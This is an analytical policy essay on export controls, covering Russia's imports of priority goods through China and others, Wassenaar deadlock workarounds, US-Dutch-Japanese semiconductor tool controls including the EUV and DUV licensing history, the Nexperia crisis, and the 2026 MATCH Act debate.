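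China's share of Russia's imports of priority goods rose from 25–30 percent before the war to about 75 percent, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in a later edition of the KSE tracker. They also found that the total value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period, although Russia needed the goods more than before. China replaced some goods much better than others. By 2025 it supplied 95 percent of Russia's static converters, which change one form of electric current into another. Hong Kong took over most of the coalition's former trade in processors, possibly by reselling Western chips.

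Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) are more pessimistic in *Working Around Sanctions*. Comparing 2021 with 2023, they found that outside suppliers had fully made up the lost imports for 73 percent of the priority goods, and that Russia was spending more on these goods than before. The 73 percent is a share of products, so a cheap bearing counts as much as an expensive processor. This explains part of the gap between the studies, but not their disagreement about spending. The KSE figures rely on what other countries report selling to Russia, and the United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the priority goods in 2023, publishes no product-level data. Risinger and colleagues say their method misses some circumvention, so the true fall was probably smaller than they report.

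India's sales show how a country outside the allied controls could supply Russia, and how Washington responded. In an average month of 2023, Russia bought $1–10 million worth of Indian electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods. In July 2024 the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for such goods, under an order that let it penalise foreign banks. Sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million by September. Risinger and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the threat of penalties, which Washington could make without any ally's consent.

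### What Russia paid

Russia paid more for the sanctioned goods it could still buy. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found that prices of these goods rose even when the seller's government had imposed no sanctions. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the Chinese goods in their study rose in price by an average of 87 percent between 2021 and 2024 when sent to Russia, compared with 9 percent for similar goods sent elsewhere. After an 87 percent rise, a fixed budget buys only a little over half as much. Turkish prices for sanctioned goods sent to Russia rose by 25 to 55 percent relative to other exports, according to Fortune (2025).

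Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 percent more than China's other customers. But Russia's premium over world prices on all its priority imports stayed below 50 percent for most of the war, because it paid other suppliers little extra for the two most valuable groups of goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on method. Russia also paid China a premium before the war, perhaps because it ordered better goods.

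Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to wider profit margins. After Western competitors left, the remaining sellers could charge more. The controls therefore increased b, the profit from backfilling, for anyone willing to sell.

In 1980, higher Soviet prices quickly drew Argentina out of the grain embargo. No government in the 2022 coalition openly resumed sales to take advantage of higher prices, even as prices in Russia climbed. It helped that Russia had bought only a negligible share of the coalition's exports of priority goods, so most members had little trade to regain.

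### Russia's veto and the lists that went round it

Russia's seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement gave it a veto over the group's new controls on advanced technology, whoever the buyer. SIPRI reports that Russia has blocked additions to the control lists of Wassenaar, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It has also kept out new Wassenaar members, including Montenegro, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

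Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still agree on minor changes to its control lists. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records new wording for lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Members did not agree on proposals covering quantum computers, advanced chips and industrial 3D printing.

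In January 2024 American and European officials discussed excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carrying on without it, an idea that became known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Russia could presumably have blocked its own removal, because members decide by consensus. Governments instead began adding the items blocked in Wassenaar to their national lists. These separate lists could match because the governments had already discussed the technical details there.

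In September 2024 the United States adopted controls of this kind, with a licence exception that let American firms send the newly listed items without a licence to countries that had equivalent controls. Washington reasoned that those countries would stop the items from reaching buyers it would have refused. The 2022 exemption had lifted American claims over goods made abroad, while this one eased exports from the United States, but both rewarded governments for matching American controls. Washington took the same approach that December, when it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new extraterritorial rule on chipmaking tools.

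CSIS had written that the EU could not require its members to control semiconductor technologies. Stratfor (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that in September 2025 the European Commission for the first time added items to the common list without waiting for Wassenaar. The new list took effect on 15 November and included equipment for quantum computing, according to the law firm Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. A buyer could no longer look for an EU country whose national list omitted these items. New Zealand had introduced its own controls on emerging technology on 30 October, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).

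Matching lists let governments avoid Russia's veto, but they are easier to abandon because a government can shorten its own list without consulting anyone. Governments also still need somewhere to compare drafts, which Wassenaar provided. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contacts with foreign governments.

### The invasion or the order of moves

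American officials mostly attributed the coalition to the war. Raimondo told Boak that the threat of an imminent attack led the countries to agree, and to do so quickly, and Kendler said that "necessity" had brought them together.

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and the EU coordinated their sanctions, but the EU's were much weaker. Its restrictions on dual-use goods covered only military uses and users, and governments could still license sales under older contracts. France went on approving thermal cameras for Russian tanks. In 2022 the EU extended the restrictions to every Russian buyer within days of the invasion, and it later closed the exception for old contracts. The allies consulted each other in both years, so the stronger controls of 2022 owe more to the scale of the attack than to consultation.

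Eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the same American administration restricted chip exports to China without its allies' explicit consent, according to SWP, a German research institute. It had the same allies and the same working group with the EU, but no shared emergency. Washington consulted first where agreement was within reach, and this selection problem makes a simple count of successes misleading.

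The Europeans accepted the asset freeze without advance talks, which suggests that shock alone could produce agreement. But a few central banks and finance ministries could carry out a freeze, while the export controls depended on customs officers and thousands of firms applying similar definitions to similar goods. Officials needed weeks to align those definitions. Early talks also produced the exemption, which addressed a complaint that European companies had made before the crisis. And governments made their promises while an invasion was still only possible, which may have made the cost easier to accept.

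Governments agreed on matching control lists for quantum computers without an emergency of that kind, although Russia's war had helped cause the deadlock the lists were meant to bypass. Few firms were selling such machines yet, so governments gave up little trade by controlling them.

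## Chipmaking tools, 2018–2025

Unlike quantum computers, chipmaking tools were already selling well in China when governments began to restrict them. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's sales in 2022, and the company had sold more than €8 billion of lithography equipment there over the previous decade, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The United States wanted to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China and took two opposite approaches. For EUV machines, it talked privately with the Dutch government, which then stopped issuing licences. For DUV machines and most other tools, it restricted American exports in October 2022 and then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow.

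### The EUV licences

EUV machines were on the Wassenaar control list before the talks began. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the entry covers lithography equipment whose light has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres (nm), the wavelength of the best DUV machines. ASML therefore needed a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch could refuse one without asking any other member. American officials began privately pressing them to refuse in 2018, and in 2019 the Dutch government stopped granting the licences.

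This required no new rule, public mention of China or vote in Wassenaar. No competitor could backfill, because no other company makes EUV machines. The request resembled Washington's 1987 request that Japan and Norway enforce a rule they had already accepted.

A government can easily reverse a licensing policy, since it doesn't have to change the law, but successive Dutch governments have kept this one. CSIS judged EUV the easiest part of the wider deal that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached in January 2023.

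### The American rule of October 2022

The Wassenaar list did not cover immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns than other DUV machines by putting water between the lens and the silicon. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agree to refuse China both EUV and immersion machines in nearly all cases. The three countries had no such agreement by October 2022.

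On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports, in a rule that also covered AI chips. CSIS describes how the parts on chipmaking worked:

- Eleven types of equipment that factories use only for advanced chips needed a licence for any buyer in China. Officials would normally refuse one to a Chinese-owned factory.
- Almost any other American tool needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. For processors, this meant chips of the 16 nm generation or newer.
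- American citizens and companies needed a licence to help such a factory, even with foreign goods that contained nothing American.

The Chinese chipmaker SMIC could no longer buy any American tools for its 14 nm factories without a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Its 28 nm factories could still buy general-purpose tools, but not the eleven advanced types.

American officials had consulted key allies while designing these controls, but no ally had agreed to match them by the time they took effect. The government also skipped the public comment period that normally comes before such a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified this in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) by citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

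According to CSIS, Washington moved first for two reasons. It wanted to act fast because Chinese companies were rushing to buy equipment before controls arrived, and it wanted to prove that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

The American controls risked handing US firms' sales in China to Dutch and Japanese competitors. CSIS estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those firms had mostly stayed out of the markets that American companies dominated, because developing a rival tool could cost billions of dollars and win few customers. With American companies out of the Chinese market, that investment might become profitable. CSIS quotes an American official who told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't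 join us".

In the earlier model, b, the profit from backfilling, started near zero and would have grown. In 2022, no foreign company sold a substitute for the eleven listed types of tool. American firms did not compete with ASML in advanced lithography, so ASML had no orders to take over when they withdrew. Acting first therefore made the allies' agreement only slightly harder to get, as long as Washington got it soon.

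### From an understanding to national rules

In late January 2023, less than four months after the American rule, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to join. Some officials preferred to call the agreement an "understanding", and nobody published a text. People familiar with it told CSIS that the two governments would restrict advanced lithography and stop their firms from selling replacements for the American tools. CSIS thought the governments were keeping quiet to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. In late February, the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) noted that Japan's trade ministry had still not officially announced any measures.

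The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament on 8 March that the government would write a national control list "with the greatest of speed", IET's *Netherlands to block chip exports to China* reported. CEPA found that her stated aims closely followed a 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, who said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. China accused Washington of coercing other countries, a complaint Schreinemacher called "understandable".

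Japan announced later that month that it would require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and its rule took effect in July. The Dutch order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), appeared in the government gazette on 30 June and took effect on 1 September. It does not mention China. Exporters needed a licence for any destination outside the EU, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) explained.

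The Dutch order brought immersion machines under control by changing a number in a formula. Both the Wassenaar list and the Dutch order calculate the smallest feature a machine can print as

smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a factor that each list sets. The Wassenaar and Dutch lists both cover machines that can print features of 45 nm or less. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35, so an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35 has a calculated feature size of 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nm, and is not controlled. The Dutch order sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nm for the same machine. An ordinary DUV machine with an aperture of 0.93 needs no licence even under the Dutch formula, which gives about 52 nm.

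The order then limited the control to the most accurate immersion machines. A chip consists of many patterned layers that must line up. Overlay is the alignment error between two layers printed by the same machine, and the order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. Accuracy matters because factories can make advanced chips on older machines by printing a single layer in several closely aligned passes, a technique called multi-patterning.

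### Did the law stand in the way?

In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan used existing laws to control chipmaking tools that Wassenaar had not listed. The Dutch minister issued the order under a decree that rests on the public security clause in Article 9 of the EU's 2021 export control regulation. According to CSIS, ASML had expected that the Dutch parliament would have to pass new laws. Japan used a foreign trade law first passed in 1949. These rules disprove the claim, sometimes used to explain the allies' caution, that Dutch and Japanese law allows controls only on items Wassenaar has listed.

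CSIS had guessed in early 2023 that the Dutch would rely on a different article, which covers goods for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It noted that the government, which had a thin majority in parliament, could do this without a vote there. Article 9 did not require a vote either. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* explains that Wassenaar's list sets a minimum that members may exceed, so neither ally had to wait for Wassenaar.

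Their laws did limit what kind of control they could adopt. Neither country had an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. Only Japan could target particular companies with export controls, and only if they were involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. These legal limits can explain some gaps in the allied rules, but not why the lists took months to appear.

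### Speed and stockpiling

Acting first let the United States restrict its own chipmaking tools sooner. The controls on listed equipment took effect on 7 October, and those on American citizens and companies followed five days later. If Washington had waited for its partners, Chinese factories could have bought American tools freely for at least nine more months, and probably longer, because the allies would have had no American rule to respond to.

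CSIS called lithography the most important foreign dependence in the Chinese chip industry. Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main types of lithography machine in 2019, and the American rule could not stop most of their sales to China. Japan's controls took effect nine months after the American rule, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after it. Both countries had announced their plans in March 2023, which gave Chinese buyers about four months to order Japanese tools and almost six to order Dutch ones.

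Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, a 72 percent increase, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited by CSIS. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because the figures include tools that no government restricted and China was subsidising new factories that made older chips. Even so, by acting first, the United States stopped the rush for American tools but left Chinese buyers time to stock up on tools from its allies.

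The risk of stockpiling is a weaker argument for acting first than it seemed in 2022, because buyers could also see from a public American rule that allied rules might follow. Buyers got no such warning from the EUV talks, and China could not stockpile EUV machines because the Dutch refused the licences. For DUV, a secret agreement on a common starting date might have worked better, but the governments would have had to negotiate it while China kept buying from all three countries.

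### Who bore the cost

The United States clearly accepted economic harm from the October rule. Companies that commented on the rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it was already hurting American firms and encouraging foreign companies to avoid American products. By Hermalin's reasoning, such a sacrifice can persuade allies that a danger is real.

No American company sold lithography machines comparable to those of the Dutch company ASML, so the United States could not share the loss it most wanted the Dutch to accept. An analyst at the bank ING estimated that the Dutch controls might affect 10 percent of ASML's worldwide sales in the worst case, or about seven-tenths of its Chinese business. But ASML predicted no material effect in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), and the Dutch government expected only 24 licence applications at first and then 20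 a year.

The costs to American companies seem to have won little sympathy in Europe. Belgium's prime minister accused the United States of "bullying" the Netherlands. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, credits the agreement to persistent diplomacy, extensive technical talks and a clear national security case. She adds that the Biden administration had built goodwill by cooperating with Europe and Japan on sanctions against Russia. She does not mention the costs to American companies, although they may have made the diplomacy easier by removing an obvious objection.

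The American government also became less willing to bear those costs alone. In October 2023 the bureau decided that it would normally approve licences under the rule on American citizens and companies if a foreign product that needed no American licence could do the same job. This policy resembles the conditional offer in the earlier model. If allies kept selling an equivalent product, Americans could help to supply it too, so an ally had less to gain by staying out of the controls. The policy also generally limited American restraint to cases where it would make a difference.

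### Washington's claim on older Dutch machines

The Dutch order of 2023 did not cover immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm. On 17 November 2023, the United States began applying its export controls to such machines with an overlay up to 2.40 nm if they contained any American parts, until the exporting country added them to its own control list.

From November 2023 ASML needed an American licence to sell these older machines for advanced production, but a factory that made only older chips could still order one freely and later use it for more advanced chips or pass it on. Just Security is therefore only partly right that the machines in effect remained unlicensed until September 2024, which let Chinese companies stockpile them and use them for multi-patterning. A commenter on the American controls had warned the bureau that Chinese factories might resell whole production lines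 to military manufacturers. The bureau answered that its rules already required permission for such transfers and that equipment makers usually had staff on site.

The Netherlands took over the licensing almost ten months after the American claim began. Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) required a Dutch licence for all machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nm, whatever chips the buyer made, so the Dutch control was wider than the American one it replaced. It took effect the day after publication, which left buyers no time to rush in orders. The government said it gave short notice to spare industry considerable disadvantages.

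In 1982 European governments ordered their companies to ignore an American claim of jurisdiction over compressors. The Dutch gave no such order in 2023, when Washington claimed jurisdiction over immersion machines on a similar legal basis. Washington had offered to withdraw its claim if The Hague adopted the control itself, and the Dutch had already accepted that the machines posed a security risk. The claim also affected few sales. The Dutch expected nine new licence applications at first and five a year after that.

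The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published that December, went much further by extending American control to foreign chipmaking tools that contained any American chip. The rule counted a chip as American if a factory had made it with American machines, which, according to CSIS, effectively included every chip in the world. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt. The United States also added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers that month.

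Six weeks after the American rule appeared, the Dutch minister signed another extension, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), which took effect on 1 April. It covers equipment that finds defects on silicon wafers or measures overlay, software for designing the masks that carry DUV patterns, and upgrades that let a controlled DUV machine process at least 1 percent more wafers an hour. Officials could hardly have drafted such a detailed list in six weeks, so they had probably started before the American rule.

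| Dutch control took effect | What it added | Licence applications the government expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2023 | Immersion machines with an overlay up to 1.50 nm, some deposition tools, protective films for EUV masks | 24 at first, then 20 a year |
| 7 September 2024 | Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50–2.40 nm | 9 at first, then 5 a year |
| 1 April 2025 | Inspection and measuring tools, more deposition and cleaning tools, DUV upgrades, mask software | No figure given |

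### Two lists that borrowed from each other

The Dutch and American lists grew closer, though neither government simply copied the other. In October 2023 the United States added three items that the Dutch order of that June already included: protective films for EUV masks, equipment for making those films, and tools that grow thin layers of silicon crystal at low temperature. The close match in wording suggests that the technical talks Kilcrease describes had produced shared definitions.

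In November 2023, the United States also began controlling tools that the Netherlands did not control until April 2025, more than sixteen months later. One type removes copper oxide from a wafer before the next layer of copper is added, and another deposits tungsten or molybdenum without a separate barrier layer. Each American update created a new gap between American and allied controls, even when the allies eventually closed the previous one.

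The American updates responded to more than security concerns. The bureau received 43 comments on the whole October 2022 rule, and it rewrote several of the tool entries because the phrase "capable of" could have covered equipment for making older chips. In 2015, the United States had dropped its controls on certain etching tools, which remove material from a wafer, because countries outside Wassenaar could supply them. The bureau restored controls only on more precise etching tools that no supplier outside Wassenaar sold. If a new supplier learns to make a controlled product and nobody updates the control, it will restrict sales without denying the buyer anything.

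### What Dutch and Japanese companies could still do

The allied lists covered equipment, software and know-how, but left much of the work inside Chinese factories alone. In February 2023 Kevin Wolf, the former assistant secretary of commerce, told a Senate committee what he expected the deal to omit, and CSIS found that the allied controls did fall short in these ways:

- The allies did not stop their citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China.
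- They did not restrict sales to particular Chinese companies, as the United States did.
- They had no specific controls on supplying Chinese firms that build chipmaking equipment.

If an advanced Chinese factory uses American and Dutch machines that are not on a control list, the American manufacturer needs a licence to repair its machines or send spare parts, and officials normally refuse one. The Dutch manufacturer can do both without a Dutch licence. The difference is smaller for listed machines, because the Dutch order also covers specially designed parts and the technology needed to use the machines.

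In October 2023 the United States narrowed its rule on services, so that Americans working for companies based in the United States or a closely allied country no longer needed their own licence for most of this work. The bureau wanted to avoid giving foreign companies a reason not to employ Americans, and it noted that allied governments had their own controls or might adopt them. The change spared ASML a problem with its American staff, but American companies remained bound by the rule.

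The United States and Japan also differed in their licensing policies. The United States treated its licence requirement as close to a ban for advanced Chinese factories. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not start from a presumption of refusal.

Firms can avoid a control that covers only exports from their own country by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and some Japanese firms legally moved production to their subsidiaries there. The American rule on foreign products prevents this for American technology, but the allies had no similar rule.

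### South Korea between the two

South Korea makes some chipmaking equipment, and Korean companies run large chip factories in China. Gregory Allen of CSIS warned in 2023 that the controls could fail if Korean industry filled the gap that American and Japanese firms left. CSIS wanted South Korea and Germany, a leading maker of components for the tools, to join the agreement.

Washington treated South Korea mainly as a country whose factories needed protection from the controls. Shortly after the October 2022 rule, it gave Korean and Taiwanese companies one-year permits to keep buying American equipment for their advanced plants in China. Alan Estevez, the American official in charge of export controls, said in February 2023 that the United States would probably next cap how advanced those plants could become. South Korea's companies could lose their permits, but the country had still not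 adopted equivalent controls by December 2024.

That month's rule therefore covered chipmaking tools shipped from South Korea, although the country could later win an exemption by matching the American controls. South Korea already had ways to restrict technology transfers. It had repeatedly stopped companies from sending technology to China, even where there was no link to weapons, under a law that protects the competitiveness of Korean industry. Those restrictions served its own chipmakers, whereas the American request would have reduced its equipment makers' sales.

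### EUV and DUV compared

The EUV control was a cleaner success than the DUV control. It began with one licensing decision and did not set off heavy buying or a public dispute over American jurisdiction. The DUV control covered the main immersion machines only after the American rule of 2022, a trilateral understanding, a Dutch order, an American claim over Dutch exports and a second Dutch order. Chinese companies bought heavily in the meantime.

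Whether Washington acted or consulted first explains only part of this difference. EUV tools were already on the Wassenaar control list, and their only supplier, ASML, had no established EUV sales in China to lose. DUV tools had competing suppliers and a large Chinese market, and Russia could veto any new Wassenaar entry. These conditions would have made DUV harder to control under either approach.

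The sequence from 2021 to 2023 is better evidence for acting first. The idea of a joint policy on immersion machines had been public for well over a year, and American officials had consulted allies about the 2022 rule without securing a promise to match it. Japan and the Netherlands agreed less than four months after Washington acted alone. Russia's invasion of Ukraine may also have helped by making Europeans more wary of China and more willing to work with Washington, but it came more than seven months before the rule and had not by itself produced an agreement on chip tools.

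The Dutch control has since become harder to reverse. In 2023 Schreinemacher resisted a common European policy, calling export control "a national competence". In September 2025 the European Commission added the most accurate immersion machines to the EU's common list. Staatscourant's *Intrekking van de Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen* (2025) removed them from the Dutch list because the EU listing replaced the Dutch one from 15 November. A later Dutch government could still grant licences generously, but it could not abolish the licence requirement on its own. The older immersion machines, which the Dutch had listed only after Washington claimed control over them, stayed on the national list.

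## Pressure on allies by rule and by deadline, 2025–2026

In September 2025, the European Commission added ASML's most accurate immersion machines to the EU's common list. That same month, the United States again acted first, issuing a rule that soon covered a Dutch company.

### Nexperia and the affiliates rule

On 30 September the US Commerce Department published the affiliates rule, under which any company at least half owned by a company on the department's lists of restricted buyers faced the same restrictions as its owner. Before that, a listed company's subsidiaries could generally go on buying American goods.

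Nexperia, based in the Netherlands, makes cheap, simple chips that control airbags, lights and power systems in cars. Its Chinese parent, Wingtech, had been on one of the lists since December 2024. Around the end of September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia under Cold War-era emergency powers. In early October it suspended the chief executive and gave Wingtech's voting rights to an independent administrator.

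The Dutch government denied that it was responding directly to American pressure. But according to court documents described in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026), Dutch officials had told Nexperia that it might escape the American restrictions if it removed its chief executive. American officials warned the Dutch before the rule came out, but Tan compares the warning to a ransom note.

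More than 70 percent of Nexperia's chips go through China for assembly, testing or packaging. China barred the company and its subcontractors from exporting those chips, and told Nexperia's Chinese staff to ignore orders from the Netherlands. By late October Volvo and Volkswagen were warning that factories might close. Honda plants in Mexico shut down, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026.

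The earlier model left out retaliation of this kind. If retaliation reduces the ally's payoff by r, the ally joins after a first move only when s + p > π + b + r. In the starting case, an r of 5 raises the threshold that s + p must exceed from 12 to 17. China's leverage over the Netherlands came from ordinary packaging work, so a government can face a large r even where its own firms hold the choke point in advanced technology.

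### A suspension renewed for two months

At the end of October, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce in their trade war. Washington cut tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule, and in return China paused its controls on rare earths and promised to curb chemicals used to make fentanyl. China then eased its ban on Nexperia's exports, and the Dutch government gave up control of the company. By the time Washington suspended the rule, it had been public for about six weeks, and the Dutch company and its European customers had borne much of the harm.

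The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China matched this by extending the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also postponed until 27 January a near-ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, as *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. The rule has become a bargaining chip that either government can raise again every few weeks, and companies half owned by listed Chinese firms cannot tell whether it will apply to them in the spring.

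### What the MATCH Act covers

Members of Congress wanted something firmer. The MATCH Act, introduced in the House on 2 April 2026, would control chipmaking tools in two ways.

The first covers whole countries, China above all. It applies to tools that no "country of concern" makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The U.S. House of Representatives text names all immersion DUV machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Dutch controls stop at an overlay of 2.40 nm, so the bill would add the less accurate machines that ASML can still sell without a licence. The bill also names tools for making vertical connections through a chip, for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt.

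The second covers factories that make advanced chips, those of Chinese toolmakers, and all plants run by five Chinese chipmakers (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC). The bill would bar them from receiving anything under American jurisdiction, which it defines to include foreign products with any controlled American content and products containing a chip that American technology or equipment presumably helped to make. Existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, are exempt.

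The servicing rules may matter as much as the sales rules. A ban on servicing would gradually make the machines that Chinese factories have already stockpiled less useful, which a ban on new sales does not do. Servicing includes installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. For example, an ASML engineer who helped SMIC recalibrate a machine bought in 2023 over a video link would be servicing it.

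### What happens on the last day

American officials would have to open talks with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries as soon as the bill became law. After 150 days they would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier had matched the controls, or name those that had not. For the countries they named, they would have to either claim direct jurisdiction over the tools or restrict American components that foreign toolmakers need. They could extend the deadline once if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply.

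The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a softer version on 22 April, set out in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | As introduced | Committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Tools covered in all cases | Everything already under licence, all immersion DUV machines and three other types of tool | Tools that officials already normally refuse to license, two entries on the American control list and part of a third |
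| Licences to sell to the listed factories | Refused | Normally refused |
| Licences to service tools there | Refused | Required, with no explicit order to refuse |

News reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days.

### Tied to the defence bill

A companion bill went to the Senate Banking Committee in April, and supporters have since tried to attach the measure to the annual defence bill. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the House passed its defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate's was stalled. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, on 3 December endorsed a group of chip export bills that committee members want in the final defence bill.

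The MATCH Act was still not law on 8 December 2026. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said it was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill if Congress could not amend it in time, in which case Congress would take it up in 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected enough support for further limits on China, partly because of a controversy over the possible smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips.

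The White House has distanced itself from the bill. When EU officials complained, it told them that the bill was Congress's own initiative, according to a senior European official cited in the Taiwanese press (葉, 2026). CSIS had warned in the spring that a legal mandate would limit the administration's room to bargain with Beijing.

### Level terms for American firms

Supporters argue that American firms have lost sales that allied firms kept. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor, said in a statement published by Senate Democrats that American restrictions are stronger than close allies' and that the status quo "puts American companies last". American toolmakers, unlike Dutch ones, need a licence to repair unlisted machines in advanced Chinese factories.

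This complaint fits Japan better than the Netherlands. Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in etching and other steps, so equal rules could stop it from taking their Chinese customers. ASML's lithography machines have no American rival, so banning them would not win back sales for American firms and could be justified only on security grounds.

That argument is fairly strong. The January 2023 understanding left gaps in servicing and in sales to particular companies, which the allies have not closed in nearly four years. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, Washington used to adopt stricter rules first and give the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up, and Congress now thinks that time has run out. The House committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that without these tools China "can't make their own chips", and probably won't be able to for years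 (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). This is overstated, because Chinese factories already make chips on the machines they have.

An article in Just Security proposes using the MATCH Act as a threat alongside another bill, the STRIDE Act, which directs the State Department to negotiate shared controls along the whole chip supply chain. The article cites the Battle Act as a precedent, although Truman and Eisenhower kept aid flowing when allies broke that law's terms. It also offers a model for rewarding allies, a trade agreement that gives Taiwan better access to the American market and requires it to write the foreign direct product rule into its own law.

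### Objections in law and practice

The Dutch government objects mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Its foreign ministry said in November that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European Community made much the same complaint about the pipeline ban in 1982.

In April 2026 China also issued regulations that let it forbid foreign companies operating there to comply with foreign rules it considers improper. ASML could then face conflicting American and Chinese laws and be unable to obey both. Just Security argues that Beijing would have no foreign jurisdiction to object to if allies adopted the controls themselves. But Beijing punished Nexperia after the Dutch government acted under Dutch law, so national rules offer limited protection.

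CSIS adds that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control items that Wassenaar has not listed, but both countries' 2023 rules contradict this. The list of factories is a harder legal problem, because Dutch export controls cannot target particular companies and Japanese ones can do so only in narrow cases. The bill would accept other measures with "the same practical effect", so the two countries might be able to use a workaround, such as refusing every licence for a wider range of tools.

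Time is also short. After Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding with Washington in 2023, Japan's controls took almost six months to come into effect and the Dutch controls more than seven. A 150-day deadline would give both governments less time than that to negotiate, draft and adopt wider rules, although the committee's 240 days might be enough.

The United States may also lack the negotiators it needs. CSIS reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many employees, including experts who negotiated earlier agreements. The original bill would give the agencies 60 days to list every tool and factory it covers, while the same staff would also be expected to negotiate abroad.

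Two further objections concern the effects on industry. China's main memory chipmakers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines, and memory prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026. CSIS expects a sudden cut-off to push them higher. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would make Chinese firms build their own tools faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and in December 2025, before the bill existed, China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half their equipment at home. Chinese lithography machines still meet only about 1 percent of the country's needs.

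### The Hague, Brussels and Tokyo

China provided 27 percent of ASML's revenue in 2025, according to CSIS, and about a fifth by late 2026. JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, 葉 reported. If China's share stays near a fifth, that cut would equal about half of ASML's revenue from China. The Dutch government had expected its 2023 and 2024 controls to lead to only a few dozen licence applications a year, so π, the profit it must give up, is much larger this time.

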